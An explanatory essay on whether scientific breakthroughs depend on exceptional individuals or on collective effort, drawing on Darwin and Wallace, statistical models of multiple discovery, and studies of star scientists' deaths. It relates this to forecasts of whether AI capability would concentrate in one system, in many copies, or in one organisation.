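# Individual and collective intelligence in scientific progress, and whether intelligence can be concentrated

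## What is being asked when progress is credited to individuals or to groups?

Historians and sociologists have argued since the nineteenth century about where scientific progress comes from. Some hold that a few exceptional people make the discoveries that count. Others hold that discoveries grow out of accumulated knowledge, shared tools and many people's work, so that if one discoverer had died young, another would have made much the same discovery. People who forecast the development of artificial intelligence (AI) face the same question, because they need some view of whether progress depends on better minds or on more of them.

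A breakthrough is a discovery or invention that a lot of later work depends on. Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems, as distinct from the abilities of its members. The two can differ, because a committee may solve a problem that none of its members could solve alone, or fail at one that any of them would have solved alone.

### Darwin and Wallace

Natural selection is the theory that species change because organisms vary, produce more offspring than can survive, and pass on the variations that helped the survivors. Charles Darwin arrived at it in the autumn of 1838. He wrote a sketch in 1842 and a longer version in 1844, and showed the theory to a few friends, but published nothing about it for the next fourteen years. In February 1858 Alfred Russel Wallace, a professional specimen collector working in the Malay Archipelago, had the same idea, wrote it up within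 a week and posted the essay to Darwin.

On 18 June Darwin wrote in a letter *To Charles Lyell*, the geologist who had been pressing him to publish, that Wallace could hardly have made a better abstract with Darwin's 1842 sketch in front of him. He added that all his originality would be "smashed". A week later he pointed out in another letter *To Charles Lyell* that his 1844 sketch contained everything in Wallace's essay at greater length. Lyell and the botanist Joseph Hooker settled the matter by presenting both men's work to the Linnean Society of London on 1 July 1858. The Linnean Society's *160th anniversary of the presentation of "On the tendency of Species to form Varieties"* (2018) lists the material presented as extracts from Darwin's manuscript, an abstract of a letter he had sent to the American botanist Asa Gray in 1857, and Wallace's essay. Neither author attended, and nobody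 discussed the theory at the meeting. The following May the Society's president remarked that the year had brought no striking discoveries of the kind that revolutionise a science. Wider debate began after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in November 1859.

Sociologists call a discovery a multiple if two or more people or teams make it independently, and a singleton if only one does. Natural selection is a multiple. Darwin and Wallace worked separately and neither took the theory from the other, but they had some contact and drew on much the same material. Darwin wrote to Wallace in December 1855 to ask for skins of domestic fowl, and in January 1858 Wallace told a friend that Darwin was preparing a great work on species and varieties. Both had read Thomas Malthus on how population presses on food supply, and Wallace had read Darwin's account of his travels.

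### Who changed the course of events?

A person's counterfactual contribution is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them, including how much later the discovery would have come. Wallace (1909) estimated his own in *Acceptance Speech on Receiving the Darwin-Wallace Medal*. He told the Linnean Society that he would have had no part in the discovery if Darwin had published after ten, fifteen or even eighteen years of work, and he called himself "a very bad second". This probably understates his contribution a little, because his essay forced Darwin to publish. Without it, Darwin might have spent years more on the much longer book he had begun in 1856.

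Darwin is a harder case. Prospect's *What if...Darwin had been lost overboard?* (2013), a column of counterfactual history, disputes the usual view that Wallace would have taken Darwin's place, on several grounds. Wallace was exploring in the Far East until 1862 and could hardly have finished a big book much before 1870. His 1858 essay made little impression even with Darwin's name beside it, and some historians doubt that he had clearly grasped selection as acting on individuals rather than groups. On this account, only Darwin saw how breeders' choice of which animals to mate could serve as a model for nature. The Victorians would still have believed in evolution, but in the version Herbert Spencer and others took from Lamarck, in which animals pass on characteristics they acquire during life. *Evolving Without Darwin* (Dentinger, 2014) reviews the historian Peter Bowler's book-length version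 of the case, in which something like natural selection appears only in the 1890s, in the work of the biologist Raphael Weldon and the statistician Karl Pearson.

The dates of Wallace's travels are well established. The claim that nobody else would have discovered natural selection is weaker. Once Darwin and Wallace had published in 1858, nobody had any reason to discover it again, so we cannot tell from later history who would have been next. The evidence from before 1858 is mixed. At least three writers (Wallace names Wells, Matthew and Prichard) had already stated the principle, but none of them changed biology by doing so.

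How much difference Darwin made depends a good deal on what counts as the discovery. Belief in evolution would have spread without him, and several people had thought of the bare principle of natural selection. But in 1859 only Darwin had made a case for it strong enough to force biologists to respond, and according to Bowler, a substitute would have taken more than thirty years to appear. Two people can agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether Darwin was replaceable, because one is thinking of the principle and the other of the book.

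### How was the work distributed?

Wallace also said in his speech that a fair division of credit would be proportional to the time each man had spent on the theory before it was first made public, "as 20 years is to one week", or about a thousand to one. Darwin took the same view on the day Wallace's essay reached him. He told Lyell that his own book would not lose its value, since "all the labour consists in the application of the theory".

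Time is a crude measure of contribution, and we can't tell from it whether Wallace's week was harder to replace than Darwin's twenty years. Comparing only their time also leaves out most of the people involved. Darwin drew his evidence from many writings on biology, horticulture and agriculture, and so from the observations of people the usual story doesn't name. He also turned to collectors for specimens, and Wallace was one of them. If everyone's hours were counted, natural selection would look like the work of a large, loosely connected crowd, with Darwin doing nearly all of the assembly.

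Many people supplying the materials and one person putting them together may be a more common arrangement than either a lone genius or a team of equals. The chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar discusses it in Scientific American's *Is the age of scientific genius over?*, a reply to the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, who doubts that science will see another Darwin or Einstein. Jogalekar grants that projects like the Large Hadron Collider or the Human Genome Project are beyond any individual. But he thinks a single theorist might still explain what a huge collaboration had measured, and he suggests that Darwin did something similar. How many people supplied the materials is a separate question from how able the person who put them together had to be.

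### What level of ability did the decisive step require?

Wallace asked why he and Darwin had explained the origin of species when some of the best minds of the age had tried and failed. His answer has rather little to do with intellect. Both had been ardent beetle collectors when young, which he thought the most important point, because no other group of animals shows a collector so clearly how many slightly different species there are. Both cared more about the outward variety of living things than about their anatomy. Both then travelled in some of the richest regions of the earth, with long periods alone to think about what they saw, and both had Malthus in mind while their observations were fresh. Spencer and Thomas Huxley had "great intellect" but lacked the collector's turn of mind. Lyell had gone into other research early. Wells, Matthew and Prichard had the principle of natural selection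 but knew too few of the relevant facts, or cared too little about the problem, to see what it could explain.

If this is right, the step needed a rare combination of interests and experience, and a good mind but not necessarily an extraordinary one. Wallace called the solution "really so very simple", but he was a modest man of eighty-five speaking at a celebration. A more serious problem is that he listed what two successful people had in common without looking for people who had the same advantages and failed. Henry Walter Bates collected beetles with Wallace in England, sailed with him to Brazil in 1848 and stayed for eleven years, but did not arrive at natural selection. The difference may have been ability, the influence of Malthus, or luck, but two successes and one failure are far too few cases to tell.

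A discovery can be close to inevitable and still require rare ability, so the two questions have to be kept separate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only one person in a million could take a certain step, and that each year a hundred thousand new people learn enough about the problem to try. A capable person then appears about once every ten years. If these arrivals are random, the chance of thirty years passing without one is e⁻³, or about 5 per cent, so the discovery is close to inevitable within a few decades. Without the person who actually made it, the discovery would have come ten years later on average, and that decade is the person's counterfactual contribution.

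If a million people a year reach the problem, the step is exactly as hard as before, but the expected wait falls to one year and the discoverer's counterfactual contribution shrinks with it. Conversely, a simple step can go untaken for a long time if hardly anyone is in a position to see it, which is roughly what Wallace thought had happened with natural selection.

### The heroic and the social theory

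The heroic theory takes its name from Thomas Carlyle, who argued in lectures of 1840 that the history of the world is at bottom the history of great men. Francis Galton gave it a more scientific form in *Hereditary Genius* (1869), where he traced eminence through families and concluded that the highest ability is very rare and largely inborn. The best evidence for the theory is that hundreds of educated naturalists had the same books and museums as Darwin, yet almost none of them thought of natural selection. It is hard to explain why Darwin and Wallace succeeded where the others didn't by appealing only to the state of knowledge in 1858.

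The American sociologist William Ogburn took the opposite side. In 1922 he and Dorothy Thomas published a long list of multiples, discoveries made independently by two or more people, and argued that inventions become almost inevitable once a culture has the necessary parts. In 1961 the sociologist of science Robert Merton proposed that multiples are the normal pattern. He suggested that many apparent singletons are cases in which a second discoverer gave up after seeing the result in print. Merton still believed in genius, and thought that a great scientist does in one career what would otherwise take many lesser scientists. How far the record of multiples supports these claims is a statistical question, but the social theory's logical strength is that it explains coincidences such as Wallace's letter to Darwin proposing natural selection, which should be very rare if discoveries depend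 on unique minds.

Whether a discovery took rare ability and whether it would have happened without its discoverer are separate questions, and much of the quarrel comes from each side using its answer to one to settle the other. Heroic theorists see that a step took rare ability and conclude that it would not have happened without the discoverer, while social theorists see that two people took the step and conclude that ability mattered little. The arithmetic above shows that neither conclusion follows. If two of a generation's many naturalists made the same discovery, that is good evidence that neither was indispensable to the bare idea, but both could still have been extraordinary.

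### Why the dispute bears on AI

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training, in which a computer adjusts a very large set of numbers until the program does well on examples. The finished model is a file, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run many instances of it, called copies, at once. An agent is a model set up to work on a task over many steps using tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment. Many agents can be copies of one model. Transformative AI is AI that would change the economy and the pace of research on the scale of the industrial revolution.

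The statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument for expecting a sudden change. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion," in which AI improves AI at an accelerating rate.

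In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) sets out the argument for an intelligence explosion premise by premise. He notes that it assumes intelligence exists and can be compared between systems, which a critic might deny. He also distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which machines think faster but not better, and mentions in a footnote the "population explosion", a rapid growth in the number of artificial researchers that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had considered. An argument about better minds does not automatically apply to faster or more numerous ones.

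The old dispute matters to Good's argument because he compares the machine with an individual, "any man however clever". If individuals design machines, a machine that beats the best individual will design a better machine than people can. But if a whole field designs them, through thousands of people and a long record of trial and error, beating its best member is much easier than beating the field. Someone who holds the heroic theory can therefore accept Good's inference almost as it stands, but someone who holds the social theory will want to know what the machine has in place of the field.

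One possible replacement is more copies of the machine, which is why the phrase "concentration of intelligence" is so slippery. It can mean any of the following:

- ability concentrated in one mind, so that a single system is far more capable than any person or any rival system;
- many copies of one mind, which do a large share of the world's thinking between them even if no copy is remarkable;
- control by one organisation, which decides what such minds work on, whoever or whatever does the thinking.

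Exceptional ability in one mind, many copies of one mind, and concentrated control can easily occur separately. A company could run a million copies of a mediocre model and hold a great deal of control with no exceptional ability anywhere. If a developer published a model's file for anyone to download, copies of one mind could spread widely while control stayed dispersed. The history of science offers fairly direct evidence about ability in one mind but almost none about copies, because no scientist has ever been copied. Wallace, the nearest thing to a second Darwin, differed from him in politics, religion and working habits.

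A forecaster who thinks breakthroughs need ability that no number of ordinary researchers can replace has reason to expect one dominant system, because the first to exceed the human range could do what everyone else could not. Someone who thinks progress is limited mainly by a shortage of competent labour would expect it to come from large numbers of cooperating copies. Someone who thinks it depends on experiments, institutions and techniques spread through a whole society would expect a broad and gradual gain as people and firms learn to use the new tools. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI who took up Good's argument, discusses part of this question as "local versus distributed" intelligence explosions, meaning whether one project pulls ahead of the rest or many share the growth.

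Counterfactual contribution also matters here in practice. If several developers are close to the same result, one of them stopping work would delay it only slightly, however brilliant its staff, whereas the decisions of a developer far ahead of the others could change the date by years.

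## Would the discovery have been made anyway?

*Are Inventions Inevitable?*, a 1922 paper by Ogburn and Thomas, lists 148 discoveries and inventions that more than one person made independently, including natural selection. According to the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010), they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. They found five men with a claim to the steamboat and at least six who said they had independently applied electricity to the railway. Ogburn and Thomas asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

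The electric railway is a favourable example because it is little more than two existing machines put together. It's harder to identify the existing parts of a scientific theory, or to tell when a culture has all of them.

In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), Robert Merton reported that he and Elinor Barber had examined 264 multiples, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, 17 had four, 6 had five and 11 had six or more. He went further than the list alone supports, proposing that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that look like singletons (quoted in the blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science*). The historian John Hedley Brooke describes singletons, on this view, as "forestalled multiples", since rivals give up once a result is in print. Merton's evidence included the fact that scientists worry a great deal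 about being beaten to a result, which would make little sense if nobody else could reach it.

This is plausible, and it means that any list of multiples is too short. But it also makes the hypothesis very hard to refute, because a defender can explain away any singleton as a race that ended early. Merton saw this problem, and *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes him calling his own hypothesis "apparently incorrigible".

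### Merton's account of genius

Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, argues that the heroic and social theories conflict only when people push them to extremes. As a compromise, he proposes that one great scientist does the work of many lesser ones. On his account, others would eventually have made each of a genius's discoveries, but it would have taken many people to make all of them.

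His main illustration was the physicist Lord Kelvin. Merton and Barber went through about 400 of Kelvin's papers and addresses and found 32 discoveries that, by Kelvin's own testimony, somebody else had also made. Some of these other discoverers were as eminent as Hermann von Helmholtz, but several were much lesser figures. So Kelvin was replaceable for all 32 discoveries, but it took 30 people to replace him.

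I think the compromise is basically right about discoveries like these, but the method can only find discoveries that somebody else also made. If Kelvin had also discovered something nobody else would have found for a century, it wouldn't be among the 32. The comparison also treats the discoveries as independent. Where one result depends on another, thirty people with one piece each may take much longer than one person with all the pieces, because each has to wait for the others to publish.

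Merton was also careful about the word "inevitable". For any multiple discovery, we know who succeeded but usually not how many others tried and failed, so we don't know how many scientists must work on a problem, or how able they must be, before a solution becomes likely. He concluded that if a funding agency decides duplication is wasteful and pays only one team to work on a hard problem, a discovery that would otherwise have been nearly certain may not happen for a long time.

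### The chance model

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed in 1963 that a pattern like Merton's could arise by chance. He compared scientists to 1,000 blindfolded men reaching into a tree that holds 1,000 apples, where each apple is an idea ready to be discovered. Some apples end up with one hand on them, some with several and many with none.

The mathematics needs only a few assumptions. Many people might hit on a given idea during some period, each has a small chance of doing so, and they act independently. If the average number of discoverers per idea is μ, the probability that an idea gets exactly k of them is close to the Poisson distribution:

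P(k) = μ^k e^(−μ) / k!

In Price's orchard, μ = 1. The chance that nobody finds a given idea is then P(0) = e^(−1), or about 37 per cent, and the chance that exactly one person does, P(1), is the same. The remaining 26 per cent of ideas have two or more discoverers. Historians see only the 63 per cent of ideas that somebody found, and about 42 per cent of those are multiples, even though more than a third of the available ideas went undiscovered.

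With 1,000 ideas the model gives 264 multiples, the same total as Merton's. That agreement comes from choosing 1,000, and the real test is how the multiples divide up:

| Number of discoverers | Poisson model, μ = 1 | Merton and Barber |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 11 |

The fit is good for two, three and four discoverers, which is nearly the whole list, and poor for the largest multiples.

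We can also use the model to calculate how replaceable a discoverer is. If a randomly chosen discoverer were removed, the number of other people who find the same idea would still have mean μ, because everyone acts independently. At μ = 1, there is therefore a 63 per cent chance that somebody else makes the discovery in the same period. For 95 per cent of ideas to be found, μ would have to be about 3, and then about 84 per cent of all discoveries would be multiples. So a long list of multiples is weak evidence for inevitability unless we also know the number of singletons, which neither Ogburn and Thomas nor Merton counted.

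The model covers only a fixed period, so a determinist can reply that an idea everyone misses in that period is still there in the next and will be found eventually. That may well be true, but it is a weaker claim than the one the lists seemed to support.

### Was it luck?

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, in *Select Publication Abstracts*, summarises two papers in which he tested Price's suggestion. In 1978 he found that a Poisson distribution predicts almost all the variation in both the Merton and the Ogburn and Thomas lists. The fit implied that a large proportion of ideas were never found, and Simonton concluded that luck matters so much that neither the genius theory nor social determinism is tenable. In 1979 he compared chance, genius and the spirit of the times (the *zeitgeist*) as explanations, using data on 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors. He examined the distribution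 of multiples, overall and within disciplines, and whether more eminent people took part in more multiples or were more often first. Chance explained the data best, followed by the *zeitgeist*.

The 1978 conclusion against genius seems too strong to me. The Poisson formula doesn't require everyone to have the same chance of success. Even if a few people are a hundred times more likely than their colleagues to hit on a particular idea, the number of people who do so will follow a distribution close to Poisson, as long as each person's chance is small. A good fit is therefore compatible with very unequal ability. The data on eminence in the 1979 paper bear more directly on genius.

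The bottom row of the table has a further problem. In a Poisson distribution, the ratio of three-person to two-person discoveries is μ/3, the next ratio is μ/4, and so on, so each pair of neighbouring counts gives its own estimate of μ. Merton's counts give 0.85, then 1.3, then 1.8. A single μ can't produce this rise, and the obvious explanation is that some ideas are much easier to reach than others.

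Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, find the same long tail in four collections of multiples, including Merton's, Simonton's and one from the Protein Data Bank, in which proteins count as the same discovery if their similarity score is above 50 per cent. They conclude that Merton had the wrong distribution but was right that breakthroughs are inevitable. Inevitability doesn't follow, because a longer tail can mean both more multiples and more missed ideas. Suppose a fifth of ideas are ripe, with an average of four discoverers each, and the rest are hard, with an average of a quarter of a discoverer. The overall mean is 1. Compared with a case where every idea has an average of one discoverer, the share of discoveries that are multiples rises from 42 to 54 per cent, but the share of ideas that nobody finds also rises, from 37 to 63 per cent.

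In this invented example, about nine in ten singletons come from the hard group. If one of those discoverers had not existed, the chance of anyone else making the discovery in the same period would be only 22 per cent. We could then learn a lot from multiples about ripe ideas, but rather little about the discoveries people usually have in mind when they talk about genius.

Better modelling of the lists also cannot settle how many ideas were missed. Computer simulations of the chance model have added complications, such as scientists hearing about each other's successes and failures, and ideas varying in difficulty. These versions produce the same distribution of multiples but different numbers of ideas that nobody finds.

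### Were they the same discovery?

All these counts depend on the assumption that the people grouped together found the same thing, but the grouping can be loose. The steamboat entry, for example, groups the Marquis de Jouffroy, who ran his boat on the Saône in 1783, with Robert Fulton, who ran his on the Hudson in 1807. Fulton used a different engine and could learn from many attempts made in between.

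Thomas Kuhn studied the conservation of energy, a standard example of a multiple. He identified twelve people who had grasped essential parts of the idea within about two decades. But they had started from different problems and said different things, and Kuhn thought it was "not really the simultaneous discovery of energy conservation". In his view, several people had produced pieces that physicists later recognised as belonging together. If he was right, energy conservation is not a true multiple, but it still supports the social theory because the finished principle needed many contributors.

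Researchers have recently searched citation records for multiples, which at least replaces a historian's choice of cases with a fixed rule. Li and colleagues used the disruption index, which is high when later papers cite a paper without citing the work it built on. They took 12,564 highly cited, disruptive papers published since 1900 and grouped those that had displaced the same earlier paper. To support this grouping, they report that a disruptive paper and its most-cited reference share a field 62 per cent of the time, against 1.5 per cent by chance. But the fields are as broad as molecular biology, where two papers can displace the same predecessor with quite different findings.

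Another problem with one of their examples is that James Watson and Francis Crick used X-ray results from Rosalind Franklin's work to build their model of the double helix. In that example, Franklin and Raymond Gosling's 1953 paper on DNA is counted as an independent proposal of the same structure. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing are a better example, because in 1936 they used different methods to establish the same limit on what can be computed.

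Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, point out that the disruption index can miss simultaneous discoveries. If one of two matching papers cites the other, that citation alone can move the citing paper's score from the maximum of 1 to the minimum of −1. They instead train a model on the citation network that gives each paper two positions, one reflecting the work it drew on and the other the work that followed. Papers whose second positions nearly coincide are candidates for simultaneous discovery. Of 80 papers they annotated, 64 were simultaneous but only 34 were independent, often because the same authors had spread one breakthrough over two papers. Counting all 64 as independent would have nearly doubled the true number.

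The management scholar Michaël Bikard uses a simpler signal: later scientists habitually cite two papers together in the same bracket, as people do when they think two teams deserve equal credit. These "paper twins" let him compare different teams that made roughly the same discovery. In a 2018 study of twins with one team in a university and another in a company, Bikard found that inventors were more likely to cite the company's paper in their patents. So even when a discovery was going to happen anyway, who made it can affect whether other people use it.

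### How long would the wait have been?

The best evidence on delay comes from discoveries that other scientists didn't hear about, because the news couldn't lead them to stop working on the same problem. Henry Cavendish left much of his electrical work unpublished. In the early 1770s he measured how electric force falls off with distance, a law that Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published in 1785. In 1781 Cavendish found the relation we call Ohm's law, which Georg Ohm published in 1827. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, but hardly anyone noticed until three botanists reported similar results in 1900.

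Merton was right that others would make these discoveries again, but the waits were about twelve, forty-six and thirty-four years. Mendel's case also supports Merton's argument that duplicate discoveries are useful, because a single announcement can easily get lost. Some ideas need many announcements. *Re-inventing Willis*, for instance, traces the mathematics of branching processes from the 1840s through at least six later reinventions in a century. This mathematics describes how family names die out and chain reactions grow. The same paper cites Stigler's law, that no discovery is named after its original discoverer. The law is a joke, but it's a good reason to be wary of lists compiled from the names in textbooks.

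General relativity is the standard candidate for a discovery that would have come much later without Albert Einstein. Someone else would probably have found his earlier theory, special relativity, soon after he did, because Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had most of the mathematics by 1905. Physicists had far less reason to look for general relativity, which explains gravity as the curvature of space and time, because Newton's theory worked extremely well. Its clearest failure was a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit of 43 seconds of arc per century, which most astronomers hoped to explain in some less drastic way. Leopold Infeld, who worked with Einstein in the 1930s, recalled him agreeing that others would soon have found the special theory, but doubting that anyone would have found the general one by then.

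Einstein had rivals. Gunnar Nordström published a different relativistic theory of gravity in 1912, and the mathematician David Hilbert arrived at closely related equations in November 1915, within days of Einstein. But Hilbert had heard Einstein lecture on the unfinished theory that summer, so his work is poor evidence of what would have happened without Einstein. Einstein also depended on other people, especially his friend Marcel Grossmann, who introduced him to the geometry he needed.

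There was at least one other route to general relativity. In 1939 Markus Fierz and Wolfgang Pauli wrote down equations for the kind of particle that would carry gravity in a quantum theory. By the 1960s Richard Feynman and others had shown that, if such a particle also responds to its own energy, the theory leads to Einstein's equations. That suggests a delay of perhaps thirty to fifty years. The delay could have been longer, because these physicists knew what answer they were looking for, or shorter, because more people might have worked on the problem sooner if it had still been open.

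Even if that is about right, one case can't show how common such discoveries are, particularly one that people chose because it is so unusual. How much a delay matters also depends on how much people would have used the discovery in the meantime. Physicists made fairly little use of general relativity before the 1960s, so a forty-year delay to it might have mattered less than a five-year delay to penicillin, which was saving soldiers' lives by 1944.

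## How much do the best scientists contribute, and what happens when they are gone?

A broader way to judge how much leading scientists contribute is to count everyone's publications. Alfred Lotka, a statistician at an American insurance company, did this in 1926 using an index of chemistry papers and a historical table of discoveries in physics. He found that the number of authors with n papers was roughly proportional to 1/n², a pattern now called Lotka's law. For every 100 authors with one paper, about 25 had two, 11 had three and one had ten.

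The table shows this calculation for an imaginary field in which 10,000 people have written one paper each and nobody has written more than a hundred.

| Papers per author | Authors | Share of authors | Papers | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 61% | 10,000 | 19% |
| 2 to 10 | 5,500 | 34% | 19,300 | 37% |
| 11 to 100 | 850 | 5% | 22,600 | 44% |

About 5 per cent of authors write 44 per cent of the papers. The share depends on the upper limit assumed for the number of papers one author can write. If that limit were a thousand, authors with more than ten papers would account for 61 per cent.

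The law is only approximate, and the numbers depend on how people count papers. *Bibliometric analysis of publications on necroptosis from 2001 to 2021*, a survey of research on one form of cell death, found 19,671 authors on 3,245 articles, and 74 per cent of the authors appeared only once. Lotka's figure was 61 per cent, but he credited joint papers to the senior author alone. The survey also counted only papers on necroptosis, so someone who appears in it once may have published many papers on other subjects.

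Very unequal output does not require very unequal ability. In 1957 William Shockley, co-inventor of the transistor, listed eight things a scientist has to do well to publish a paper, such as choosing a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result and knowing when to stop and write it up. If output is proportional to the product of these eight abilities, someone who is 50 per cent better than a colleague at each will publish about 26 times as much, since 1.5⁸ ≈ 26. We therefore can't infer from Lotka's law that the top 5 per cent are far more able than the rest, or that the other 95 per cent are dispensable.

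### Do breakthroughs rest on minor work?

The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote that experimental science had advanced largely through the work of "astoundingly mediocre" men. Sociologists turned this into the Ortega hypothesis, which holds that breakthroughs require a mass of modest, specialised contributions. The name is a little unfair to Ortega, who thought that geniuses create the framework within which ordinary specialists can do useful work. The rival Newton hypothesis, named after Isaac Newton's remark about standing on the shoulders of giants, holds that great scientists build mainly on the work of other great scientists.

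The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested the Ortega hypothesis in 1972 by looking at whose work physicists cited. Physicists mostly cited a small number of people, concentrated in a few leading departments. Even the minor papers of eminent physicists were cited more than the papers of little-known ones. The Coles tentatively suggested that science might progress just as fast with far fewer scientists.

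Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010) ran a much larger test in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?* They took nearly 870,000 papers from 2003, with almost 10 million references to papers published since 1996, and ranked both the citing and the cited papers by the citations they received over five years. They reasoned that if the Ortega hypothesis were right, top papers and middling papers would cite middling work equally often. But papers in the top 1 per cent cited other top papers more often than the rest did, and middling papers cited more middling work. These differences appeared in the life and health sciences and, though much smaller, in the physical and social sciences.

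To check whether the pattern arises because authors lazily cite whatever is already famous, Bornmann and colleagues repeated the analysis using only references to papers from 2002, which were too new for anyone writing in 2002 or early 2003 to know how many citations they would collect. The pattern hardly changed, so the fame of the cited papers can't explain it, although the fame of the people who wrote them still could.

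A bigger problem is that Ortega's hypothesis, as sociologists use it, is about what breakthroughs need, while the test measures what top papers cite relatively often. A top paper might cite more elite work than an average paper does and still depend completely on a few obscure measurements. Bornmann and colleagues concede most of this. They found that a notable share of the references in top papers went to medium-impact work, and they say nobody knows whether the top papers would have been possible without it. The pattern could also come from fashion, because papers on a popular topic get many citations and mostly cite other papers on the same topic.

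### Why citations may flatter the elite

In 1968 Robert Merton, drawing on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, argued that when an eminent scientist and an unknown one do similar work, the eminent one gets most of the credit. He called this the Matthew effect, after the line in Matthew's gospel that to everyone who has, more will be given. If citations follow reputation in this way, citation counts exaggerate how much science depends on its leaders.

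The Matthew effect also applies to funding. Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt (2018) compared Dutch researchers who had just won an early-career grant with others who had just missed one, although reviewers had given them almost identical scores. Over the next eight years, the winners received more than twice as much funding. They presumably did some good research with it, so the Matthew effect influences what scientists contribute as well as how much credit they get. A scientist can make a large, real contribution that the runner-up would also have made with the same grant.

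Citations also leave out much of the work that supports a discovery. Experimental physicists rely on techniques and devices improved by generations of earlier researchers, whom they rarely cite. Technicians and instrument makers may never appear in a list of references. Ortega was writing about experimental science in particular, so citation studies miss much of the evidence that would support the Ortega hypothesis.

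A better test would be to remove a scientist and see what changes. Researchers can't do this deliberately, but deaths, political purges and migrations sometimes have much the same effect.

### When a star dies suddenly

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) studied 112 eminent academic life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research. They tracked 5,267 of the stars' coauthors and matched nearly all of them with similar scientists whose own eminent coauthor was still alive. If the two groups' output moved in parallel before the death and then diverged, the death is the most likely explanation. Sudden deaths are useful here because neither the star nor the coauthors could prepare for them.

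After the death, the coauthors' output fell by about 8 per cent, with each paper weighted by how often its journal is cited. Some of that was the loss of papers they would have written with the star, but their output of other papers still fell by about 5 per cent. The fall took three or four years to become clear, and there was no sign of recovery, so grief is an unlikely explanation.

The average star had 47 coauthors. If each of them lost 5 to 8 per cent of their output, the combined loss equals the entire output of two to four coauthors, in addition to the papers the star would have written alone. That is a substantial effect for one person, but far short of the thirty scientists it took, by Merton's count, to replace Kelvin.

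Most of the coauthors had not published with the star for years (the median gap was eight), so they had lost more than help with a current project. Azoulay and colleagues also checked whether stars had helped their coauthors get grants. Coauthors whose star had connections to the funding panels of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, did no worse than the others. Nor did coauthors who worked at the same institution as the star. But the quarter whose research topics overlapped most with the star's suffered an extra loss of about 11 per cent, though this estimate is only just statistically significant. The most natural reading is that coauthors had been relying on the star for ideas.

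### Who fills the gap?

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) followed subfields instead of people. A study of coauthors can't show what happened to their subject, because somebody else may have taken it over. The title comes from the physicist Max Planck, who wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die.

This study covered 452 deaths, including some that followed a long illness. The researchers took each paper from the five years before a star's death that listed the star as last author, the usual place for the head of a laboratory. They used an algorithm from PubMed, the main database of medical research, to find other papers on similar topics, and counted each resulting cluster as a subfield. The 3,076 subfields had an average of 76 papers each by the year of death. The researchers compared them with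 about 31,000 subfields of stars who were still alive.

These counts exclude the star's own papers. Papers by the star's former collaborators fell by about 21 per cent, while papers by everyone else rose by about 9 per cent. The collaborators had written only about a ninth of the papers to begin with, so the increase made up for the decline. Total output rose by about 5 per cent, but this estimate is too imprecise to distinguish confidently from no change.

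The newcomers' papers were also good, judging by citations. Non-collaborators published about 38 per cent more papers that ranked in the top 1 per cent for citations, but no more that ranked in the bottom quarter. The extra papers came mainly from outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions, but brought in more recent ideas and mostly did not build on the star's work. However, a separate measure of disruption gave little evidence that they had overturned established ideas in the subfield.

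Azoulay and colleagues doubt that stars had deliberately shut outsiders out, because in the five years before their deaths only three of the 452 had sat on an NIH funding panel and another three had edited a journal. The influx of outsiders after a star's death was about 13 per cent for stars with above-average citations and about 4 per cent, statistically indistinguishable from zero, for the rest. Perhaps outsiders had not wanted to compete with someone so dominant. They also seemed to stay away when many of the star's old collaborators sat on funding panels, although this is only a correlation.

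The evidence does not show that science would do better if stars retired earlier. Azoulay and colleagues wrote in the abstract of an earlier draft that stars "tend to hold on to their exalted position a bit too long," but they were rightly more cautious in the published paper. The outsiders did not publish more in total after the star's death, so their new papers must have replaced work they would have done elsewhere, and nobody knows what that work was worth. Most of the effect also came from stars who died relatively young, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the problem were old scientists refusing to let go.

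Together, the two studies suggest that many leading scientists are hard for their collaborators to replace but fairly easy for their subfields to replace. After the loss of a star, the people who shared the star's ideas became less productive and stayed that way, yet within about five years the subfield was publishing as much as it would have with the star. The replacements take the research in a somewhat different direction.

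### Expulsions and arrivals

We can learn little from single deaths about what happens when a country loses many leading scientists at once. Germany did in 1933, when the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome academics from universities. Some departments lost many of their best people and others lost nobody, for reasons unrelated to the quality of their research. The economist Fabian Waldinger compared these departments in three papers.

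In the first (2010), he found that doctoral students in mathematics did much worse when their department lost good professors. Improving the quality of a department's faculty by one standard deviation raised a student's chance of later becoming a full professor by 10 percentage points. In the second (2012), he studied the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their jobs and found no evidence that losing even very good colleagues in the same department made them less productive. This agrees with *Superstar Extinction*, where working at the same institution as the star made no difference.

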